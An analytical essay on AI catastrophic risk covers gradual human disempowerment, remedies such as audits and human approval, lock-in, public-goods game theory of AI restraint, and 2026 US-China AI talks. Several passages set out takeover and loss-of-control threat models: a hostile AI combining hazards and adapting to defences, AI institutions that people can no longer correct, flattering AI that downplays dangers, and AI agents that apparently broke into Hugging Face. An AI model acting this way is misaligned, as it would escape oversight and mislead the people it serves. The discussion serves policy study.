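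Not all supporters of adaptation claim it would work against an AI takeover. Toner limits her argument about adaptation buffers to misuse by people. She writes that societies have long experience with new technologies putting powerful tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than people, and she feels "much less sanguine" about adapting to those. Her proposals for utilities and disease monitoring might still help early in an attack by an AI, but that would not mean people could adapt to losing control of it.

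### Extreme climate change

Most climate outcomes that scientists have assessed would leave many people alive and able to respond, even where adaptation had reached its limits. The clearest exception would be a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate, as may have happened on Venus. The IPCC reported in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of causing this. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed moderate warming as endurable. In a rough ranking of 11 possible causes of sudden extinction, he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth and runaway warming last. The ranking was his own judgement, offered as a starting point for discussion.

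Kemp and colleagues disagreed with the more relaxed view of climate change in *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, arguing that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, including extinction, and calling for a research programme on them. In his 2023 chapter, Kemp reports that more than 60 per cent of the IPCC authors who answered a *Nature* survey expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century. Less than a tenth of the mentions of temperature rise in the IPCC's reports concerned warming that high. He also puts the chance of at least 4.5°C of warming at 18 per cent if greenhouse gas concentrations double.

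Kemp rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and calls the precise number largely baseless. He also objects that Ord mainly asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. People might die out even on a habitable planet if hunger, war and disease reinforced one another. Kemp offers no number of his own and says that nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could lead to extinction.

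His own illustration begins in 2075 with 4°C of warming. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO starts to cool the planet with reflective particles, which worsens international tensions. A nuclear war follows, and the nuclear winter stops the cooling programme. A few billion people survive but face rapid warming, new diseases and an altered form of smallpox. They cannot rebuild the industry they need to cool the planet again, and eventually the last person dies in New Zealand.

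People in this story have many chances to adapt before they die out. Kemp writes that a more equal and cooperative world with suitable technology might have survived the same conditions. So even his dissent supports investing in adaptation, as well as in emission cuts that would make each stage less likely.

Kemp doubts that any single hazard is likely to cause extinction directly, and he thinks looking for one leads to science fiction. His argument also counts against simple stories of AI takeover. A hostile AI might be an exception because it could deliberately combine several hazards, change its plans when people found a defence, and attack again while they were trying to recover. Climate change can also harm people repeatedly, but the harm isn't deliberately timed for when they are least able to respond.

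## Could a society recover from gradual disempowerment?

People might also lose control of their future without dying. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary competition could cause this even if no AI system tried to seize power. They published a shorter version as a conference paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Unlike after extinction, people would still be alive to try to regain control. Their success would depend on whether votes, strikes and other ways of correcting institutions still worked.

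### How people could lose their leverage

Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Rich countries collect roughly half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social contributions, which fall mostly on wages. Cultures need people to pass them on, so beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended not to last. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, the pressure to treat people well weakens.

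Each loss can make the others worse. Suppose a delivery company replaces its drivers and managers with AI because its competitors have. The former staff have less to spend, so shops care less about what they want. The former staff also pay less tax, so the government depends more on the company and finds it harder to regulate. The company can spend some of its profits persuading the public that human managers are wasteful, and voters who believe this will not ask for new rules.

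David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration". He thinks it arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete with other states. If so, democracy could weaken once states no longer need such citizens.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with oil states, whose governments rely on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' work. It overstates the case by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on public services, although their citizens cannot vote them out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison therefore suggests that a country's institutions matter most before the money arrives. This supports the paper's main proposal to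 tax AI use early, while governments still have reason to share the proceeds.

People could lose power gradually and still live well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three kinds of disempowerment. AI systems may dominate people, leave them unable to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. A sudden takeover would bring domination at once, but under gradual disempowerment AI could be deciding the future long before anyone went short of food.

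By then, people's usual ways of correcting a society's course might have little effect. A strike hurts an employer by stopping work, but it stops little if AI does the work. If people account for 5 per cent of a country's spending, even a boycott they all joined would cost companies only 5 per cent of their sales. Voters could still replace a government, but the new ministers might need the same AI systems as their predecessors to draft laws and measure whether they were working.

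### Would ownership and aligned AI protect people?

Tom Davidson, who doubted that a six-month lag would doom defences against a hostile AI, is also sceptical of this argument. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that people who lose their wages may still own companies and land. All income still goes to people if AI systems own nothing, and people can tax any income that AI systems do earn. For example, if AI systems earned 60 per cent of national income and the government took half of that in tax and gave it to people, people would have 70 per cent of national income.

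Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated, because only some people own much capital. But he doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would lose control too, unless their AI was misaligned. He thinks they could ask a truthful AI what was happening and coordinate to stop it. He guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI.

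Rule by a tiny elite might feel much like disempowerment to most people, but a society may recover from it more easily because human rulers die, quarrel and sometimes agree to share power.

Kulveit replied that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and that people can keep a legal title while losing the powers that came with it. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. A commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, which nobody could have missed. The example shows that formal ownership is not enough to keep control, but is poor evidence that people would lose power without noticing.

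Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. People already delegate a great deal without becoming powerless. For example, a patient who follows a surgeon's advice can still refuse the operation or find another surgeon.

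This defence depends on whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge, which could leave ministers approving whatever it recommended. If the AI served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship. Duvenaud argues that even if AIs were aligned with their individual users, competition would still push people to hand over more control, because anyone who held back would fall behind.

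The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that people must first align AI and then solve a separate problem, which is to find a stable arrangement in which they keep effective control even though AI outcompetes them at nearly everything. Davidson's attempt to strengthen the argument shows how the second task might fail. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, and they come to believe it is fine for AI systems to use resources for their own ends. Truthful AI is available, but few people want it. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

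### Who could still enforce a remedy?

Davidson's most practical objection is that gradual disempowerment leaves time to respond. He expects that as the problem develops, people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help them, so he would leave most of the work until then. Waiting makes sense only if the remedies still work once the problem is obvious.

Bernardi and colleagues list several remedies for loss of control to AI decision-makers. The table below gives a rough judgement of who could enforce each at three stages. In the early stage, AI mostly gives advice and people can still do the work themselves. In the middle stage, AI makes most decisions, but people hold the formal powers and some still know how to do the work. In the late stage, AI runs most of the economy and government, and neither needs people's labour.

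| Remedy | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on automating high-stakes posts | Lawmakers and regulators | Lawmakers, against agencies and firms that rely on AI | Nobody, unless the AI complies |
| Human approval of decisions | Officials who know the work | Officials with time for a few cases | Officials who cannot judge what they sign |
| Audits | Independent human auditors | Auditors who need AI to follow the records | Other AI systems |
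| Whistleblower protection | Courts | Courts, while insiders still see the decisions | Hardly anyone, as few insiders remain |
| Shared incident reports | Regulators | Regulators, with AI sorting the reports | AI systems reporting on one another |
| Removing a harmful AI decision-maker | Its employer or a regulator | A government that can recruit replacements | Nobody, without great disruption |

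Bernardi and colleagues compare limits on automation to drug trials, because an AI would have to prove trustworthy before taking a high-stakes role. Such limits are easiest to pass before anyone depends on the AI. For example, once a tax office has dismissed its inspectors, a ban on automated assessments would cut off the government's income.

Human approval lasts longest where decisions are rare and high-stakes. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2023 bill in the US Congress to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own, and a president could keep the power to approve a launch even if AI ran everything else. Human approval is much harder to keep in a benefits office. If 50 officials each spend ten minutes on a case, they can review 2,400 cases in an eight-hour day, which is 24 per cent of a daily load of 10,000 decisions but only 2.4 per cent of 100,000.

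Auditors face the same growth in volume. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI systems to produce work and records that people find increasingly hard to check, which would lead organisations to rely on AI auditors. Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single institution would notice, but they help only if somebody can act on it.

Removing a harmful AI from its post is the strongest remedy. Bernardi and colleagues envisage something like competition policy, in which officials overrule companies that harm consumers. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "irreversible entanglement", in which people cannot remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. A country that removed AI from its defences would also be exposed to rivals that had not. At that stage, a government might have the legal power to remove an AI but be afraid to use that power.

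Some defenders of greater AI autonomy rely on politics as the final safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation through which AI agents could hold assets and face legal liability. It answers the worry that such corporations would accumulate power partly by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is a good answer for the early stage, but for later stages it assumes that these powers will still have a substantial effect, which is the point in dispute.

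Kulveit's argument assumes that societies now have working ways to notice and correct their mistakes. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that these may already have weakened. If public understanding has declined, people may fail to recognise the problem even in the early stage.

It is hard to tell who is right because there is no agreed measure of human control, as David Manheim points out in a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025). He notes that even now, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably get a company to switch off a particular data centre. Any measure of lost control therefore has to start from the limited control people have today. One partial measure would be how long an agency needs to overrule or replace its AI, and whether that time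 is growing.

### What would make the loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and must never again have a realistic way to regain it. A country under foreign occupation may meet the first condition for decades and still recover.

A simple calculation shows how a long loss differs from a permanent one. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the chance that people regain power in each year, given that they have not done so already. The chance that they never regain it is

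(1 − r₁) · (1 − r₂) · (1 − r₃) · …

If the yearly chance of recovery stays at 5 per cent, disempowerment has only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a century and will almost certainly end eventually. If the yearly chance starts at 5 per cent but shrinks by a tenth each year, people have about a 60 per cent chance of never recovering. These numbers are invented, but they show that permanence depends heavily on whether the chance of recovery keeps shrinking.

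In the past, societies kept some chance of recovery because dictators died, their successors changed course, soldiers refused orders and foreign rivals intervened. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove most of these opportunities for recovery. An institution could store an exact record of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors. It could use some AI systems to interpret those goals in new situations and others, which would not age or change sides, to enforce them. Finnveden and his co-authors think such an institution might last for millions of years, provided no outside power was strong enough to overthrow it.

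Later generations might not accept the goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, which would have absorbed moral faults that many people at the time did not recognize. If those systems had then run courts and schools, they might have kept people from outgrowing these faults.

This kind of lock-in requires AI that follows its instructions very faithfully. In Kulveit's scenario, institutions gradually stop following human wishes, so they might keep changing. That would not necessarily help people, because a society's rules could change every year without people having any part in making them.

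### Can a group regain power without economic weight?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In both accounts, feedback only makes matters worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to organise against AI that threatens their work or freedom, perhaps well before it can replace them. Many of those affected are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did. Writers in the American film industry went on strike over AI in 2023 and won limits on its use, though the studios still needed writers at the time.

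Jedlička's older examples are less encouraging. During the Swing Riots of 1830, English farm workers smashed threshing machines that took away their winter work. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Most male farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. By then farming employed a much smaller share of British workers, so the labourers gained political power as their economic importance fell. But they could still strike, and the Liberal government that gave them the vote expected many of them to support it.

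Native American tribes in Washington state had much less economic weight. Treaties of the 1850s guaranteed their right to fish in their usual places, but state officials spent decades restricting their fishing and arresting them. In 1974 federal judge George Boldt ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the fish available for harvest. When the state resisted, federal courts took over much of the fishery's management, and the Supreme Court largely upheld the ruling in 1979. The treaty right became effective again because a court that the state could not ignore chose to enforce it.

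In both cases a weak group got help from more powerful people, who needed its votes or felt bound by a law. These cases give some support to critics who want to preserve people's legal rights during the transition to advanced AI. They give less reason for hope if all of humanity loses power, since no more powerful group of people would remain to help. Aligned AI could provide that help if it still had influence and regarded people's rights as binding.

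Another country could also help a society recover. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems, and criticises Kulveit for assuming a fairly uniform process worldwide. A country that kept people in charge could show others how to do it, or shelter people who wanted to restore their own institutions. But if keeping people in charge made that country poorer or weaker than its rivals, competition might force it to stop. International agreements that reduced this pressure would therefore also protect other countries' chance of recovery.

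### Would it matter if people were content?

People might adjust to disempowerment by no longer minding it. Whether this would be successful adaptation depends partly on why they stopped minding. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it changes to fit what is available without the person realising. This differs from deliberately learning to want what one can have, and from trying something and disliking it. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the old desire returns when the option becomes available again.

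The economist Amartya Sen used a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine, to show why satisfaction can be misleading. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of the widows, although women were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met women in rural India who had not protested about malnutrition or dirty water until a government programme showed them they could expect better. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that a society should consider what people can do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities includes taking part in the political choices that govern one's life.

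By that standard, contentment could reduce disempowered people's distress, but their loss of political power would remain as residual damage. People who judge a life only by how satisfied it feels would disagree. They have a point that not every modest ambition is a symptom, since someone may be glad to leave public affairs to others. Mowshowitz thinks it is possible in principle to plan for a future that is good for people even if they do not control it, but he expects this to be extremely difficult.

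Elster's sign of an adaptive preference suggests testing for one by giving people back the choice and seeing what they want. A town could return some planning decisions from its AI to elected residents for a year, then let everyone vote on whether to keep the change. If they then chose the AI, their contentment would be good evidence that they preferred the arrangement. This test would be impossible if disempowerment were permanent, because nobody could give the choice back.

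Satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to whether people are being disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The study covers individual chats, which are very different from the loss of a political system. But users tended to rate conversations with more potential for disempowerment more favourably, so a company that relied on those ratings to improve its chatbot could make the problem worse while its customers reported being happier.

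## Who has reason to pay for local adaptation and for global mitigation?

Measures that prevented extinction or a permanent loss of control would benefit every country, including those that paid nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good and expect countries to supply too little of it, because each would prefer that others pay. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are the standard example. Adaptation looks easier to fund, since a country that builds a sea wall keeps most of the benefit.

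### Fifty countries and a sea wall

Suppose each of 50 countries can buy a unit of mitigation, such as closing a coal plant early, which costs 10 and gives every country a benefit of 1. Together they gain 50, but the country that pays gets back only 1, so no country buys any if each considers only itself. A sea wall also costs 10 but is worth 15 to the country that builds it. Countries therefore build walls, even though the same money would do more than three times as much good spent on mitigation.

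A treaty can help, because its members can agree to pay if the others do. Suppose members buy one unit each as long as this leaves them better off. With 11 members, each pays 10 and receives 11. If one left, the other ten would each pay 10 to receive 10, so they would stop buying, and the country that left would lose its gain of 1. A twelfth country has no reason to join, because it already receives 11 without paying. The treaty therefore ends up with 11 members and produces a total gain of 440, compared with 2,000 if all 50 countries took part.

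### Does adaptation weaken climate treaties?

Now suppose every country has a sea wall, which halves the benefit of each unit of mitigation to 0.5. By the same reasoning, the treaty needs 21 members before it is worth having. Adaptation nearly doubles both the treaty's membership and the amount of mitigation, but the total gain falls to 315 because each unit does half as much good. If the walls cut the benefit below 0.2, mitigation would not be worth its cost even if all 50 countries joined.

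Published models differ on whether adaptation makes treaties larger. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, found that it can. Normally, when some countries cut emissions, others have less reason to. Adaptation adds an opposing effect. If those cuts lead a country to expect less warming, it builds less protection, and its own emission cuts become more useful to it.

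In their model a country's benefit, B, depends on total mitigation, Q, and on its own adaptation, x, which costs D. It follows from their assumptions that when Q rises, the value to the country of a further unit of mitigation changes by

B_QQ + (B_Qx)² / (D_xx − B_xx)

The subscripts mark second derivatives. The first term is zero or negative, because each extra unit of mitigation usually helps less than the one before. The second term is positive and reflects the country's lower spending on adaptation. If the second outweighs the first, countries tend to cut emissions more when others do, and larger treaties can be stable. Bayramoglu and colleagues conclude that the fear that adaptation will reduce incentives to cut emissions may be unwarranted.

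Borrero and Rubio (2021), in *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game*, are more pessimistic. They assume that countries choose their adaptation before their emissions, as they would with dykes, and that adaptation can reduce the damage from emissions but cannot come close to eliminating it. A treaty covering both responses could hold 100 countries together only if adaptation could remove 99.96 per cent of the damage from each extra unit of emissions. Otherwise only three countries sign. A treaty covering adaptation alone attracts at most six. An adaptation treaty can make sense because a country with good dykes has less reason to limit its emissions, so its dykes indirectly harm its neighbours.

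*International Environmental Agreements in the Presence of Adaptation* finds nearly the opposite, that more effective adaptation makes the stable treaty larger. Borrero and Rubio attribute the difference partly to how that model treats damage, and note that its treaty members act first and outsiders respond. They also describe a 2008 model by the economist Scott Barrett in which some poor countries cannot adapt at all. In that model, adaptation improved the prospects for a treaty, but apparently not by much when countries had a lot to gain from cooperating. Countries also choose both mitigation and adaptation in Barrett's later model, from *DIKES VERSUS WINDMILLS* (2021), and he says the model offers no neat solution.

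These results give little support to a general rule. They do show that countries sign most readily when a treaty requires little of them or when little is at stake, so a long list of signatories is a poor measure of success.

### Countries that cannot afford the wall

The example assumes that every country can raise 10 to spend. A poor government may be unable to borrow that much, or may pay so much interest that the wall is no longer worthwhile. The usual way of valuing a wall also disadvantages poor places. A wall in front of a slum might save as many lives as one in front of a financial district but prevent only a third of the property damage, so a planner who counted only property damage would reject it.

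Rich countries could pay instead, but most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Each donor also has some reason to wait for others to pay, so funding poor countries' adaptation is itself a collective problem. This may be one reason public adaptation finance covers only about a tenth of the estimated need.

Even within a country, adaptation is rarely a private good. Banda (2019), in *Climate Adaptation Law*, calls it a public good at several levels and across borders. A sea wall protects every house behind it, including those whose owners didn't pay, so cities, not householders, generally build sea walls. Economists can call adaptation a private good only if they treat a whole country as one buyer.

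Countries also differ in how well they could cope with harm from AI. Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators such as income per person, tax revenue as a share of the economy, how quickly organisations install patches, and how many cybersecurity specialists a country has. Poor countries tend to do badly on most of these. They may rely less on digital services, which gives hackers less to disable, but that would not help them against an engineered virus. Few of them have any influence over a frontier developer.

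### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Economists used to assume that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions, which is true of emission cuts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest does. If country i contributes xᵢ, the supply is

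Σxᵢ, max(xᵢ) or min(xᵢ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If everyone works on a single wall of even height, its strength depends on the sum of their efforts. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. If each family builds its own stretch of wall, the city's safety depends on the lowest stretch.

The rules help to show who would pay for different AI measures.

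| Measure | What determines the protection | Who has their own reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | The best method anyone finds, and whether each developer uses it | A developer or government with a lot to lose |
| Restraint by AI developers | Sometimes the least careful developer | Depends on the gains from continuing |
| A patch to shared software | The best patch anyone writes, and whether each operator installs it | Large users, though each can wait for another |
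| Disease surveillance | The places where outbreaks start | Local governments in part, and every country they protect |
| A hospital's backup systems | Mainly the hospital's own effort | The hospital and whoever funds it |

Only the backup systems closely resemble the sea wall in the example, and even they help others somewhat, since neighbouring hospitals would have to take the patients if they failed. Software patches and disease surveillance are adaptation too, but most of their benefit goes to people who did not pay for them. The same is true of the information-sharing networks that Bernardi and colleagues list as a defence against cyberattacks. A bank that reports how intruders got in mainly helps other banks, and may embarrass itself. If a government leaves people and organisations to pay for their own adaptation, they will therefore fund backup generators more readily than early warnings.

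Hirshleifer found that the undersupply is worst under the best-shot rule, because once one party is likely to do the job, nobody else has much reason to. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experimental results that match this prediction. PHP seems to be a real example, since most websites depend on it but few of their owners help maintain it.

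Publishing an alignment method also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because each developer still has to use it, even if it makes a model slower or more expensive. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that cheap renewable power gave even people who did not care about the climate a reason to switch, but that safe AI is unlikely to gain a similar advantage over unsafe AI.

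Global disease surveillance depends heavily on the countries where it is weakest, because an outbreak can spread from them unnoticed. Testing arriving passengers in other countries helps, but it detects an outbreak only after infected people have travelled. Countries may also suffer for reporting what they find. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many countries banned travel from southern Africa within days. Rich countries could pay for laboratories abroad and promise compensation to countries that report outbreaks early.

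Under the weakest-link rule, people have less reason to leave the work to others, because a family that lowers its stretch of the wall loses the protection too. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters. But Varian shows that when the parties differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. As more parties join, the chance that one of them will care very little increases, and the system becomes less reliable.

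### When nine of ten developers stop

Suppose ten developers are each building an AI system, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18.3%

If nine of them stop, it falls to 2 per cent. In this case almost every developer's restraint helps, as almost every cut in emissions does, and nobody has to wait for a complete agreement.

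The result changes if one developer is much more dangerous than the rest, for example if the tenth has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe while the others stay at 2 per cent each.

| Source of the risk | All ten continue | The first nine stop | Only the tenth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 18.3% | 2% | 16.6% |
| 2% for nine, 50% for the tenth | 58.3% | 50% | 16.6% |
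| A 2% chance of one flaw shared by all | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the second row, nine companies give up their business and the danger falls only from 58.3 to 50 per cent. Stopping the tenth alone would reduce the danger five times as much. In the third row, all ten systems would fail for the same reason, so stopping only some of them achieves nothing. The real situation could be a mixture, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

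A policy of restraint therefore has to include the most dangerous developers, who may be the hardest to persuade. A company that expects its system to be safe sees little reason to test it carefully or to join an agreement. If more careful companies leave the field, some of their staff and customers may move to that company. But with fewer competitors, it might also slow down. Restraint by nine companies could also delay the danger if the tenth could not build a dangerous system without learning from their work.

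Within a country, the law can constrain the tenth developer. Varian's analysis suggests that where the weakest effort decides the outcome, a court should set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay for a failure. Every party then has reason to meet the standard and to expect the others to do the same. Damages would not deter a developer from causing a catastrophe that left no courts to award them, so regulators would need to enforce the standard before any harm occurred. No court or regulator can impose such a standard on the United States and China.

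### Does a shared risk of extinction change the incentives?

A country that might lose everything has its own reason to prevent extinction. Suppose it values its survival at 1,000, and a measure costing 10 would remove a 2 per cent chance that everybody dies. The measure is worth 20 to that country alone, so it should pay even if the other 49 countries contribute nothing. But it would refuse to pay 100 for the measure, although the measure would be worth 1,000 to all 50 together.

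Something similar helped protect the ozone layer. In the 1980s, American officials estimated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would benefit the United States, by preventing skin cancers, even if no other country took part. The 1987 Montreal Protocol then restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join.

But an AI power that stops must consider what happens if its rival continues. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two dangers in a race for dominance: a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, and one that keeps control could gain a "strategic monopoly" and do as it liked with its rivals. Although the first danger gives every state a reason to stop, the second gives each a reason to continue while the others stop.

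A small model shows how they interact. Two powers each have one AI project, which causes extinction with probability p and otherwise does no harm. Survival is worth 1,000 to each power. If only one power continues its project and everybody survives, its lead raises the value of its position to 1,100 and lowers its rival's to 700. If both continue, neither gets ahead. The table gives the average result for one power.

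| Chance that each project causes extinction | Rival stops: stop / continue | Rival continues: stop / continue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 / 1,045 | 665 / 903 |
| 20% | 1,000 / 880 | 560 / 640 |
| 40% | 1,000 / 660 | 420 / 360 |

At 5 per cent, each power does better by continuing, whether or not its rival stops, although both would be better off if both stopped. At 20 per cent, each should stop only if it thinks the other probably will. At 40 per cent, each should stop even if its rival won't. With these payoffs, each power's best choice depends on its rival's between about 9 and 30 per cent.

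Differing beliefs can prevent an agreement even when one side is very worried. If one government puts the risk at 5 per cent, it will continue, and a rival that puts it at 20 per cent has reason to continue too once it realises the first will not stop. They have no objective measurement of the risk that could settle the disagreement.

Doubt about whether a rival will comply matters most when the danger is moderate. A power that puts the danger at 20 per cent should stop if it is at least 40 per cent confident that its rival will. At 10 per cent, it needs to be about 95 per cent confident, because it has less to gain from a joint halt and a lot to lose if its rival deceives it. Inspecting data centres could therefore be very valuable when both sides think the danger is in this range.

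A power may also help by stopping first, if its rival can see that it has stopped. Varian finds that parties in a weakest-link problem reach the best available outcome if they act in turn, because the first knows that the second will match its effort. In the model, a power at 20 per cent would follow a rival that stopped, but a power at 5 per cent would take the lead in the race. In a pure weakest-link problem, a party that does less than the others only saves effort, whereas an AI developer that does less to restrain itself could win the race.

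Hendrycks and colleagues propose removing that prize by threatening sabotage. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would disable the rival's AI project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on its data centres. They think AI powers are already in this situation. In the model, a credible threat lowers the 1,100 that a power can expect from continuing alone. But a state would have to detect the project in time and judge correctly that it was dangerous. An attack on a data centre could also start a war, so they want governments to explain in advance what would prompt a response and to build data centres far from cities.

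### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In their 2026 talks, the US and China found it easiest to agree on cooperation against a shared threat. After a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments said they would start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both governments would suffer if terrorists obtained biological weapons, and neither would gain a lead over the other by allowing it. Even so, a serious effort to keep powerful models from such groups would probably have to cover Chinese open-weight models.

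In September, at a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the dialogue. But the White House did not say when the channel would start, and left unclear which incidents it would cover and what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent had named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject for the talks. China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

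In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of these commitments limits what either country may build, but sharing test methods could make models safer at the source. Each side would also give up fairly little by sharing them, since a country can describe how it tests a model without agreeing to delay or abandon it.

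The obstacles in the model appear in the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He told a panel, as quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the results of the September summit might already be about as much as the relationship could accommodate. Trust is also low. Before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an industrial scale.

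The modest results fit the prediction that rivals agree most easily on measures that require them to give up little. But the dialogue was only a few months old, so the results are weak evidence that nothing stronger is possible. Talks can also make later agreements easier to reach. If each government learned how the other tests its models, their estimates of the danger might move closer together, and prompt, accurate warnings from each side could give the other more reason to believe its promises.

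Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, says both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. He suggests that an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. The July attack on Hugging Face might have met that test, but the US government could not have warned anyone where the attack came from until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.
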